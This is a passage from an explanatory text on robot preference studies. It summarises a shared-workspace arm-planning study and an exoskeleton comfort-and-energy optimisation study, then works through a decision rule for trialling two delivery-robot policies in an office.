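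These studies probably make choosing from a screen look better than it is. Participants who began with the live robot could remember it while watching the videos, but someone choosing a robot in advance won't have that memory to draw on. The videos also showed a real robot in a real room. A simulation would miss whatever a screen fails to convey, and it might also get the robot's movements wrong.

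### Working beside the robot, or wearing it

Some objectives exist only when a person is doing something. In *Benefits of Multi-Objective Trajectory Adaptation in Close-Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (Chuy, Sapra and colleagues, 2023), 18 people each did a task in a workspace shared with a robot arm, which had its own task. Each person experienced three ways of planning the arm's movements. One took the shortest path, one kept the arm as far from the person as possible, and the third, CoMOTO, balanced several objectives.

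CoMOTO's movements took longer than the shortest paths but interrupted people significantly less often. They were shorter than those of the method that avoided the person. People rated CoMOTO significantly more intelligent and trustworthy, and an overwhelming majority preferred it.

People watching a video could see the arm cross the table, but it wouldn't interrupt their work, so they might have cared more about the extra time and less about the interruptions. This is a guess, because no group in the study judged the methods from video. The study also compared one compromise with two methods that each pursued a single goal, so its results support balancing the objectives but don't show which balance people want.

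A viewer can learn even less from a screen when the robot is wearable. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, looked for exoskeleton settings that were comfortable and reduced the energy used in walking. A viewer can't see comfort or energy use. The wearer feels the comfort, and the researchers had to estimate the energy from the wearer's breath.

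Three people took part, in sessions of three to four hours. The procedure was:

1. The wearer walked on a treadmill for three minutes with one combination of three settings: how strongly the device assisted in each of two phases of the hip's movement, and how long it delayed that assistance.
2. A tablet asked once a minute how comfortable the device was, on a scale from 1 to 5, while a machine analysed the wearer's breath.
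3. A statistical model used the answers so far to predict comfort and energy for every possible combination, along with how uncertain each prediction was.
4. The program chose the next combination. Each time, it drew new random weights for the two objectives and looked for a promising combination under those weights, so that it explored the whole trade-off.
5. After 24 combinations, the model's predictions gave a Pareto set for that wearer.

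The researchers then had each wearer try six combinations for five minutes each, in random order. Three came from the predicted Pareto set, and three from the set the model predicted to be worst. The Pareto combinations did better as a group for every wearer. Within the Pareto set, the model correctly predicted which of two combinations would be more comfortable, or save more energy, in 17 of 18 comparisons.

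That is encouraging for a first trial, but the tests were fairly easy. Beating the combinations predicted to be worst doesn't show that the chosen ones were the best available. Two of the three combinations from each Pareto set came from its opposite ends, where the differences in comfort and energy should be largest. The 18 comparisons also came from only three people and weren't independent.

The wearers' Pareto sets hardly overlapped. The two newcomers were most comfortable with weak assistance or, in one case, with the device switched off. The third wearer, who had used the device before, found strong assistance both comfortable and efficient. Three people are too few to tell whether experience caused the difference, though that would fit with preferences changing as people get used to a robot. A menu computed for one wearer would have been a poor guide for the others. Similarly, the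 delivery robot may affect people's comfort differently, even though its travel time is the same for everyone in the office.

In an earlier pilot, people often changed their minds about comfort within a single trial, so the tablet let wearers revise their answers. If three minutes of wearing a device can change a person's opinion, a clip of a few seconds is unlikely to settle it. But the study stopped once it had found each person's Pareto set, without requiring anyone to choose one combination to keep using.

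### Trying two policies in the building

An office could use simulated runs to narrow the choice to P3 and P4, then try each policy on the robot for a week. This would require little effort with a network that takes weights as an input.

A week of deliveries can reveal a serious error in the simulated bump rate. Suppose the robot makes 50 deliveries with P3 that week and never bumps into more than one thing on a trip. About 15 deliveries will include a bump if the true rate is 0.3, as simulated, and about 30 will if it is 0.6. P4 is the better choice for the $10-a-bump user when the rate is above 0.45, so the office could switch to P4 if 23 or more of the 50 deliveries include a bump. This rule would give the wrong answer less than 2% of the time if the true rate were 0.3 or 0.6, but it would be much less reliable if the rate were close to 0.45.

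The people in the office would also hear the motors, notice whether the robot interrupted them and find out how close it came to their desks. A week is too short to rule out rare accidents, because that would take far more runs than the office could watch. And unlike simulation, the trial involves real collisions, since P3 will bump into something about 15 times even if the simulator was right.
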